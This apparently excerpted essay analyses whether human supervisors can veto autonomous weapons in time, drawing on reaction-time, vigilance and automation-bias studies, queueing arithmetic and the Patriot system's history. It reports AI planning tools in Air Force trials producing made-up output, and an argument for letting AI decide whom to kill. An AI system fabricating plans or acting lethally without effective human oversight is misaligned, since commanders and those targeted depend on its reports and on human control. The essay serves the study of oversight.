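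Kendall has since made an argument that does not depend on speed. In July 2026 he said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, and people are confident that it is, they should let it decide (Military Times, *Let the AI do it*, 2026). Hill and Gerras, writing for the US Army War College, ask whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk might make more compassionate decisions about nuclear weapons than a leader assisted by AI. If the machine is better, a human override could do harm even if the supervisor had unlimited time. But a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a person may also make different ones, and a supervisor who can recognise those would still be useful.

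### The premise they share

Kendall and ARI both think a live supervisor prevents few wrong engagements at machine speed, meaning the catch rate *v* in the earlier formula is close to zero. Kendall infers that people should not intervene, because they add little but delay, while ARI infers that the weapon should wait until a person can do something useful.

A low catch rate cannot settle which case is right, because the answer also depends on how often the weapon makes mistakes and how much harm they do. Suppose a supervisor catches 2 of every 100 mistakes. Removing the supervisor would change almost nothing for a laser that fires over an empty desert and makes one mistake in 10,000 shots. But the same catch rate is a good reason not to launch a drone that often confuses field hospitals with command posts.

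A supervisor can also switch the weapon off after a first mistake, which the shared premise doesn't account for. DiNapoli compares a supervisor to someone making popcorn, who can't control each kernel but can stop the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. A supervisor who followed Kendall's advice not to intervene would lose this benefit.

### What would settle the disagreement

The dispute is partly about how much time supervisors have. If most weapons leave a supervisor a minute to stop a mistake, Kendall's warning applies to only a few of them. The dispute is also about attention, since supervisors may not notice a mistake even when they have a minute to stop it.

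The less often supervisors succeed, the more control depends on the foresight of the commanders who set the rules. Going without a supervisor is safer when few objects fit all those rules but should be spared. Amoroso and colleagues and the Cipher Brief contributor think people often approve targets they haven't really examined. If that is usual, requiring a human to approve each engagement again would not restore much control.

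Better design might change these answers. Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring insufficient, so their model includes checkpoints. An essay from the Modern War Institute argues that enforceable limits on a machine's authority let commanders use its speed, because they won't confidently field a system they can't limit. People who expect such measures to work will see today's failures of supervision as fixable, while Kendall would attribute them to human limits.

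Even if everyone agreed on the facts, it would still be unsettled whether the law requires a person to judge each attack as it happens or allows a captain to make that judgment the day before.

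## Is there time for a veto?

A supervisor can stop a wrong engagement only if the weapon leaves enough time for a veto. In the formula for the catch rate, *t* is the share of wrong choices that leave enough time. Distances, speeds and a few measurements of human performance are enough to estimate *t* roughly, but a supervisor's attention and willingness to act are hard to predict.

### The six steps of a veto

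First, the system displays the contact it intends to attack. The supervisor notices it, works out what it is, decides whether to stop the attack and presses the button. The signal then has to reach the weapon. The veto works only if

display + detection + understanding + decision + action + signal delay < time until the weapon can no longer be stopped

People react very quickly when they have no decision to make. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 people press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 0.231 seconds, or 0.213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and mouse. But these participants knew that a target would appear within two seconds, and they gave the same response every time. A weapon's supervisor has to recognise the rare contact that calls for pressing the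 button, and leave it alone the rest of the time.

Studies of drivers who take over from an automated car come closer to this task. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that, in 520 cases from the literature, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the car's alert to begin deliberate steering or braking. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a system designed around the average leaves them too little time. The drivers were also alerted that the car needed help, whereas a gunner gets no such alert from a weapon that has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile.

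Understanding a scene takes longer than reacting to it. In an experiment described in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then tried to reproduce the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning and most safely with seven, but another study found that they understood the situation best with 16 to 30.

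| Step | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 0.01 s, or several seconds if the radar picture updates slowly | Laboratory monitor |
| Detection | 0.13 s | Bull's-eye test |
| Understanding | 7 to 20 s | Videos of traffic |
| Decision | At most 2.5 s on average | Driver takeovers, less detection and action |
| Action | 0.1 s | Bull's-eye test |
| Signal delay | Under 0.01 s by cable, 0.25 s by a high-orbit satellite | Laboratory mouse; speed of light |

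A supervisor who knows nothing about the contact beforehand needs roughly 10 to 23 seconds in total. One who has followed it for several minutes has already done the slowest step and may need only about three seconds. Trained gunners may be quicker than drivers, but they look at symbols instead of a road and may have to ask another unit what a symbol stands for. The Patriot's automatic mode gave its operators about 15 seconds to reject a decision. Cummings and colleagues consider this too short to both identify false radar targets and check by other means whether a contact was friendly.

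ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* uses similar evidence to justify its proposed five-second minimum. It argues that drivers with less than three seconds cannot build even minimal awareness, and that they gain little after seven. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people sometimes needed 20 seconds or more. ARI also cites research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made combat identification worse, and treats ten seconds as the point at which waiting becomes harmful. But receiving information late is a different problem from taking more time to think about current information.

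The timeline also shows a difficulty with Cowen and Williams's advice to prefer approval to a veto except when the available time is close to zero. A person takes about as long to judge a contact either way, so if there is too little time to approve an attack, there is usually too little for a considered veto as well. Changing from approval to a veto ensures that the weapon fires in time, but it doesn't give the supervisor more time to think.

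### A missile coming over the horizon

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, where the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The radar can first detect it at a distance in kilometres of about

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the earth. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second it takes about 32.

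The supervisor can use only part of that time. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship must destroy the missile at least 6 kilometres away, its interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and the system needs ten seconds to establish a reliable track and calculate a shot.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| Less the last 6 km | −20 s | −7 s |
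| Less the interceptor's flight | −6 s | −6 s |
| Less tracking and calculation | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for a veto | 56 s | 9 s |

With the slower missile, the supervisor has enough time to examine an unfamiliar contact, but with the faster one, only enough to act on a judgment they have nearly made already.

A captain may also want time for a second shot if the first misses. If checking the result takes four seconds, the time for a veto against the slower missile falls from 56 seconds to 43. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to leave about one second after the missile appeared, before the ship had a reliable track. Even without a supervisor, the ship would not have time for a second attempt, so it would have to fire enough interceptors the first time.

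Several missiles at once are a bigger problem. If eight of the slower missiles appear together, one supervisor has about 11 seconds for each before the deductions and 7 seconds after them. With eight of the faster missiles, the supervisor has about one second for each.

These windows allow rough estimates of *t*. Suppose half of all judgments about identity take more than 10 seconds and a few take much longer (a log-normal distribution with a median of 10 seconds and a *σ* of 0.7). The supervisor then finishes in time in 99 percent of cases with one slower missile, 44 percent with one faster missile, 31 percent with eight slower ones, and almost none with eight faster ones.

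However, the catch rate concerns mistakes, and most objects that a ship should spare appear on radar earlier than a sea-skimming missile does. The same radar can in principle detect an airliner flying at 10,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, nearly half an hour before it arrives. The damaged fighter that met all the captain's rules was flying at only 60 metres, but over open water the radar could still detect it from 50 kilometres away. At 240 metres per second, the fighter would take more than three minutes to come within the gun's 2-kilometre limit. The gunner would have had time to save the pilot, but only by picking out that contact and connecting it with a missing aircraft. Hills along the strait or a longer-range weapon that fired earlier could shorten the warning.

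A navy can also gain time by detecting the missile earlier. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same sea-skimming missile from about 235 kilometres away, if it could distinguish the missile from the waves. Even the faster missile would then need more than four and a half minutes to reach the ship.

### Nine to 20 seconds in the Red Sea

Missiles that fall steeply from high altitude can also leave very little time. The destroyer USS *Carney* defended shipping against attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that responding to an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, according to Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. In that time, the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming toward them, whether they could hit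 it, and whether any sailors were on the open deck.

Stancy reports in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* that the crew used responses it had planned in advance. Robertson's figure is a rough range from memory, and he did not separate the crew's time from the machines'. It still suggests that a trained crew can complete a few prepared checks in less time than it might need to identify an unfamiliar object. The check for sailors on deck shows what a supervisor can add, because a radar that tracks missiles does not show who is standing near the launcher.

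### How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor may have plenty of time for each contact and still run out when there are many. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) defines it as

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

The neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. The interaction time, *IT*, is how long a person needs to deal with it. If a drone can work alone for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can handle ten such drones. If it can work alone for only 80 seconds, one person can handle only five.

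Earlier experiments put the limit at eight to twelve robots, according to the same paper. In a study of fan-out by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found that some tasks have no such plateau. The number depends heavily on the task. Adding drones that fly themselves and rarely attack may add little to a supervisor's workload, while a single gun that fires every few seconds can take up all of one person's time.

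In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated fan-out with a slightly different version of the formula, dividing the average interval between interactions by the interaction time. Their simulated building-inspection drones each needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then used a mixed-reality headset to supervise fleets of three sizes, ranging from below that number to above it. The researchers paused the simulation at intervals to ask the pilots what was happening.

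| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The formula suggested about ten drones, but at ten the pilots already knew much less about which drones had stopped and why. The fleet as a whole still inspected more points with each increase in size. Operators can therefore get useful work out of a fleet they no longer understand well, but a veto depends on that understanding. One pilot called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

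With 15 drones, the pilots relied more on the automation and mostly responded to problems as they arose. This is sensible when the system reports its own faults, as these drones did when they lost their GPS signal. But a weapon that misidentifies a target with high confidence may give no warning. Xu and colleagues tested only six people, in seven-minute missions with no enemy, and they regard 10.6 as an upper bound even for inspection work.

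The number of drones in combat can also change suddenly, and a saturation attack begins with a large increase. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them to report the colour of the one that disappeared. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy, but increases of eight or more reduced it. The participants were online volunteers, and real systems could report a missing drone automatically, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained crews.

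One person supervised 100 robots of different kinds in field studies, the highest recent number. The supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, according to *GURU* (2026). One person can evidently direct a very large group, but this is weak evidence that the same person could review each robot's target before it attacked.

### When engagements arrive faster than people can review them

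Adding supervisors helps, and queueing theory gives the minimum number. If engagements arrive at an average rate *λ* and each review takes an average time *τ*, a team of *c* supervisors can keep up only if

*λτ* < *c*

With one engagement every 5 seconds and 20 seconds of review, *λτ* is 4. Four supervisors working without a pause would still fall behind because engagements arrive irregularly, so the ship needs at least five. The laser in the earlier example, which fires at a new drone every 3 seconds, would need at least seven.

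This condition only prevents the backlog from growing forever. That would be enough in an office where every case can wait, but a decision about an incoming missile can't wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models a similar problem, in which remote supervisors oversee a fleet of self-driving cars and may all be busy when a car needs help. Under a veto, an engagement goes ahead unreviewed if every supervisor is busy when it arrives. The table applies both kinds of queue to engagements that arrive at random, on average one every 5 seconds, and take an average of 20 seconds to review.

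| Supervisors | Average wait if every engagement can wait | Unreviewed if none can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grows without limit | 31% |
| 5 | 11 s | 20% |
| 6 | 3 s | 12% |
| 8 | 0.3 s | 3% |

Five supervisors satisfy the condition, but one engagement in five goes unreviewed if engagements cannot wait for a free supervisor. Reducing this to 3 percent takes eight supervisors, twice as many as one would expect from the average workload. Real attacks are probably harder to handle, because an enemy will try to make weapons arrive together.

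The calculation also assumes that people work at a constant speed. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) points out that human operators' efficiency varies with fatigue and arousal. If pressure lengthened the average review from 20 seconds to 26, *λτ* would rise to 5.2, and five supervisors could no longer keep up even if every engagement could wait.

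Another remedy is to review contacts in groups. Eight contacts that come from the same direction at the same speed may need only one decision, and if that takes 32 seconds, the supervisor spends four seconds per contact. Two of the pilots in the inspection study suggested handling their drones in groups for similar reasons. But a supervisor who lets the ship fire at the whole group may overlook the one contact that is different, such as a friendly aircraft fleeing ahead of the missiles. Vetoing the whole group would save that aircraft but let the missiles through. Group review therefore works best when the system can separate the unusual contact before the supervisor sees the group.

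### Who sets the pace

In defence against missiles and drone swarms, the enemy determines how much time the defender has, because the weapons must be stopped before they arrive. The extreme case is an active protection system such as Trophy, which destroys rockets and missiles fired at a tank. According to ARI, these systems act within milliseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to make even a simple reaction, so even an alert crew could not veto an individual shot. The crew can control such a weapon only by deciding when and where to switch it on.

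In most planned strikes, the attacker sets the pace. A strike on a bridge can wait another 20 seconds for review, and usually another hour. Amoroso and colleagues draw a similar distinction between inherent and created time pressure, and ARI similarly exempts defences whose window is "a function of physics, not doctrine".

An attacker may have to hurry too. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away, and an enemy commander may stay in a building for only a few minutes. The share of such targets that escape during a review depends on how long they remain. In a simple model, targets leave at random after an average time *M*, and a delay of *d* lets a share 1 − e^(−*d*/*M*) of them escape. A 20-second review would lose about 3 percent of launchers if they stay for an average of ten minutes after detection, and 28 percent if they stay for an average of one minute. The larger loss could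 be serious if each launcher that escapes goes on to fire at a city.

But the review delays the strike only if the weapon has to wait for it. A drone flying at 50 metres per second needs ten minutes to reach a launcher 30 kilometres away, and a supervisor with a working link can examine the target during the flight. There is less time when the drone is already overhead, but it can often follow a launcher that drives off, unless the launcher reaches a tunnel or disappears among civilian vehicles. If it disappears among civilian vehicles, the risk of hitting the wrong one is a reason to take more care.

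The objection that there is no time for a veto is strongest when a weapon is already close and its target is about to fire or vanish within seconds. A launcher preparing to fire is much like a missile in flight, because the enemy has set the deadline. Jamming may also prevent a supervisor from reviewing a distant target, but more time would not help if the link is down. For most other strikes, when supervisors lack time to review each target, it is because of how many targets commanders want to attack. The pace of approvals reported from Gaza is an example.

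## Do supervisors notice errors and step in?

The gunner in the strait had more than three minutes to save the damaged fighter, so a shortage of time would not have killed the pilot. But the pilot could have died because the gunner didn't notice the mistake, or noticed it and didn't stop it. The other two factors in the catch rate measure how often supervisors do each: *n* is the share of mistakes they notice, and *a* is the share of noticed mistakes they stop. Psychologists have studied both since the 1940s, but their experiments can't always separate the two, because a person who does nothing may have missed the mistake or may have seen it and doubted what they saw.

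### Watching for a rare signal

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a simplified version of the job and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face, one small step per second. Twelve times every half hour, or about once in 150 steps, it jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. Each session lasted two hours. Watchers missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour, about 26 percent in the second, and only slightly more after that. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

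Later studies still found that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, but explained it differently. People also raise fewer false alarms late in a watch, so they report fewer signals partly because they demand more evidence before responding. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 students for 20 minutes and found that they grew more cautious, became worse at telling signals from everything else, and had more complete lapses of attention. Boredom is not the whole cause, as Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) concluded in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*.

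Growing caution makes a veto less reliable because it affects whether supervisors act as well as whether they notice. After an hour, the gunner may see that a contact looks odd but want more proof before stepping in than at the start of the watch. A mistaken target is also harder to recognize than the double jump Mackworth's watchers knew to look for, because it has no standard appearance. On the radar, the damaged fighter looked like a missile. Cummings and colleagues describe military operations as long periods of inactivity followed by bursts of intense action, so supervisors may be least watchful when an attack begins.

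### Losing track of the situation

People also understand a situation less well when they watch a machine handle it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people choose routes for a simulated car journey with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. They compared five levels of help, from none to full automation. At one intermediate level, the program carried out its choice unless the person vetoed it. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

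People who had worked under full automation decided more slowly than those who had worked without help. They knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. These effects were smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the effects mainly to a change from active to passive thinking.

Supervisors can lose track of the situation while a weapon runs automatically, and then perform worse when they take over. This is usually called out-of-the-loop performance loss, a confusing name here because it can affect a supervisor who is formally on the loop. It matters most when a gunner suspects a fault and switches off the automatic mode during an attack. The wrong shots stop, but the gunner then has to fight by hand with a poor grasp of what is around the ship. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*,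 a US Army Research Laboratory paper on air defence, add that operators who rarely do the job by hand lose the skill. They also admit that nobody understood the supervisor's role well enough to know how to train people for it.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Someone with a veto usually sees the machine's choice before forming their own view, which makes automation bias more likely. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. The gauges were always accurate, and the students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes.

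At six points, the aid failed to announce an event. Students without an aid responded to 97 percent of these events, but students with one responded to only 59 percent. At six other points, the aid recommended an action that the gauges on the students' screens showed to be wrong, and the students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time. A veto guards mainly against this second kind of error, in which the machine proposes something it should not.

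A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people check a machine too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. The review attributes both problems to how people divide their attention. If this is right, a second gunner with the same screen and the same competing duties may add little protection.

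*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives a measure of how much expertise helps. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
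|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise more than doubled the share of cases that radiologists got right when given bad advice, but even the most experienced group got most of those cases wrong. The radiologists were not under attack, and the images contained the information they needed.

More checking may not help if people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes contained a defect that caused no obvious trouble. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it. A gunner could make the same mistake with the damaged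 fighter. Rechecking its speed, altitude and course would only confirm that it met the captain's rules. It would be more useful to ask whether any friendly aircraft was missing.

### Friend or enemy, with advice from AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) is the largest experiment on this kind of bias in a military task. It tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In some rounds they got no advice. In the others, a human analyst or an AI then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The instructions described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

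Horowitz and Kahn expected over-reliance to rise and then fall with experience of AI. People who know nothing about the technology may distrust it, and people who know a little may trust it without knowing its limits. The results followed this pattern. The predicted chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice rose from 20 percent for those with the least AI background to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

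The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it appears. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also had good reason to want help, since on average they correctly identified 2.65 of five practice aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The fall at the expert end depends on few people, as only 25 of about 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

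In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier sample. This time they looked at rounds in which the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and AI background, they found that cadets followed the wrong advice in 8.3 percent of these rounds and the comparison group in 18.2 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

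This result is more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's review would suggest. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may have helped. But it also selects its students, and the cadets were much better at the task from the start, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft compared with 52 percent for the public. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but not for every other difference between cadets and the public, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training was the cause.

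The 8.3 percent figure is also too favorable an estimate for a weapon's supervisor, because cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice and so had a view of their own to defend. A gunner sees the weapon's choice first and may never form an independent one. The experiment did not test whether cadets would notice something the AI had failed to mention, nor did it make them wait hours before the first error.

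### How better automation can lower the catch rate

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. No navy would knowingly field a weapon that erred so often, but a more reliable weapon is harder to supervise because people are more likely to miss rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

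Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Expectations can affect whether people notice a failure even if they have never seen the aid fail. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) gave people in a simulated air traffic control task an aid that failed only once. People detected the failure more often if it came when the instructions had led them to expect lower reliability.

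Even senior executives can stop paying attention to a system they are supervising. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's driver-assistance system. It worked so well that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

Supervisors who ignore their suspicions of a reliable machine may be acting reasonably. Suppose a contact looks wrong to the gunner in 90 percent of cases where the weapon has made a mistake and 5 percent of cases where it has not. The table compares two weapons over 10,000 engagements.

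| | Weapon wrong 1 time in 10 | Weapon wrong 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mistakes that look wrong to the gunner | 900 | 9 |
| Correct choices that look wrong to the gunner | 450 | 500 |
| Share of the gunner's suspicions that are justified | 67% | 2% |
| Wrong engagements if the gunner vetoes every suspicious one | 100 | 1 |
| Wrong engagements if the gunner never intervenes | 1,000 | 10 |

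With the worse weapon, the gunner's suspicions are right two times in three, so they are worth acting on. With the better weapon, vetoing every suspicious engagement would leave about 55 real threats unanswered for each mistake prevented. A gunner who learns from experience will stop acting on such suspicions, and the share of mistakes caught will fall toward zero even though the gunner can recognise them as well as before.

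The more reliable weapon is still safer, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. It makes 10 wrong engagements without any intervention, while the less reliable weapon makes 100 with the most active supervisor. But designers can't assume that a catch rate measured on an unreliable weapon will hold for a reliable one. If they expected this gunner to keep stopping 90 percent of mistakes, they would predict one wrong engagement when the real number might be ten.

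The gunner has a better chance of catching mistakes that share a cause, such as the squadron's expired identification codes. People usually detect later failures better than the first one, so the gunner might stop the third or fourth mistaken attack, but at least two friendly aircraft would already have been hit.

Fear of blame may make supervisors even less willing to act. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. Under a veto, the weapon fires if the supervisor does nothing, and a supervisor who intervenes risks being blamed for letting a missile through.

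### Needless vetoes

Some supervisors intervene too often, which raises *u*, the share of correct choices they block. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, measured both needless rejections and missed mistakes. The participants, 36 active-duty US military personnel trained for the job, searched sonar images of the sea floor for objects that resembled real underwater threats. Software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each one. Like the systems the Navy uses, the software found many real targets but also circled harmless objects.

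The operators found about the same share of the main targets with the software (79.4 percent) as without it (78.7 percent). When rested, they accepted about 27 percent of the software's wrong suggestions and rejected about 22 percent of its correct ones. In the earlier formula, leaving time aside, *v* was about 0.73 and *u* about 0.22.

If a weapon's supervisor had the same rates and 5 of every 100 proposed engagements were wrong, the supervisor would stop between three and four of the five mistakes but would also block about 21 of the 95 correct engagements. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong engagement were more than five times as bad as an unanswered threat. The comparison is rough because the operators had up to three hours per session and lost nothing immediate by rejecting a correct suggestion. Both rates would probably change if an error meant a missile hitting the ship. They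 would also depend on the share of suggestions that were wrong, which the Navy keeps secret.

Smith and colleagues kept the operators awake for about 24 hours and tested them four times. At the end, the operators accepted 23 percent of the wrong suggestions and rejected 19 percent of the correct ones, and neither rate had clearly changed. But they had become worse at telling which of their own decisions were right, and they trusted the software less. A tired operator may therefore give a less useful answer than a rested one when an officer asks, "Are you sure?"

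People often have an understandable reason for distrusting a system. In a simulated drone task that Smith and colleagues describe, people complied less with alerts when the system gave many false alarms. In another experiment, people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. This could easily happen with a weapon, since machines often fail at things people find simple. After a gun targeted a flock of gulls, for example, its crew might distrust it even if it was better than any gunner at recognising a missile in a storm.

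People can also distrust advice just because it comes from a machine. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports that 57 computer science students tended to disagree with cyber threat assessments, taken from reports by the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, when they thought an AI had written them. Students who knew more about security were more inclined to agree with the assessments, which suggests that knowing the subject may keep people from rejecting advice needlessly.

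The cadet experiment's much higher figure for distrust is misleading and can't be used to estimate *u*. Kahn and colleagues classify 44 percent of the cadets' rounds as rejections of correct advice from the AI. Since the advice was right in only about half of all rounds, cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count appears to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

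### From students to trained crews

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, and a crew could do better or worse. Crews have more training and more at stake. They also work with the same system for months and can learn when it tends to fail, for example in heavy seas, whereas experimenters usually make failures random so that nobody can predict them. But people in an experiment suspect that something will go wrong, and they usually see several errors in an hour or two, while a crew might go years without seeing one.

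Even people with long training can act on a computer's error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, put 25 airline pilots in a simulator. At one point the computer falsely reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. The study was small and the event unusual, but the false fire warning is closer to a false target reported by a weapon than anything the students faced.

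Researchers disagree about whether out-of-the-loop effects are as strong in expert work as in the laboratory. A meta-analysis of 18 studies found that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation fails. Psychologists call this pattern the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it.

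In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had too little statistical power to rule out the effect and did not properly measure how well operators understood a failure as it developed. The operators had reported more trouble staying in the loop at higher levels of automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues also tested experts in a realistic simulation, this time of railway signalling, and confirmed some of the laboratory results.

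The critics are right that a small experiment can miss a real effect. But the nuclear study is still a good reason not to apply the laboratory figures directly to experts. Its relevance to weapons depends on how much time the operator has. Plant operators can often take minutes to diagnose a fault, as can an officer supervising drones on a long flight, but a gunner facing a fast missile can't.

Recent military trials have mostly compared how well AI tools and people write plans, not tested whether supervisors catch errors. In US Air Force trials in 2025, AI tools took tens of seconds to produce courses of action that people had needed minutes or tens of minutes to write, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*. The best of the tools also made fewer errors than military professionals, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force says AI tools outperform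 human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). However, The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that some of the tools' output was made up. A battle manager who supervises these tools has to pick out the bad plans from among the good ones, which will get harder as bad plans become rarer.

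## What air and missile defence has shown in combat

American air defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves in several wars, with lives at stake and far more practice than students in laboratory studies. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has followed the Army's part of this record closely. He first studied the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's inquiry after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

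### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator's approval for each engagement. Its automatic mode lets the operator veto an engagement, including by aborting the missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers saying that the company had adapted the rules for the automatic mode from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first American defence against ballistic missiles, and the Army deployed it briefly in the 1970s.

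Safeguard's crew gave approval and the computer did nearly everything else. That suited a weapon meant for the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost nothing else was flying. With Patriot, engineers moved the engagement envelope lower, among aircraft of all kinds, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

The automatic mode also gave operators little control beyond letting it run or stopping it. Hawley writes that it had few "decision leverage points", meaning places where operators could influence how the system chose and handled its targets.

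Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, because its rules could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the system because it was already available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

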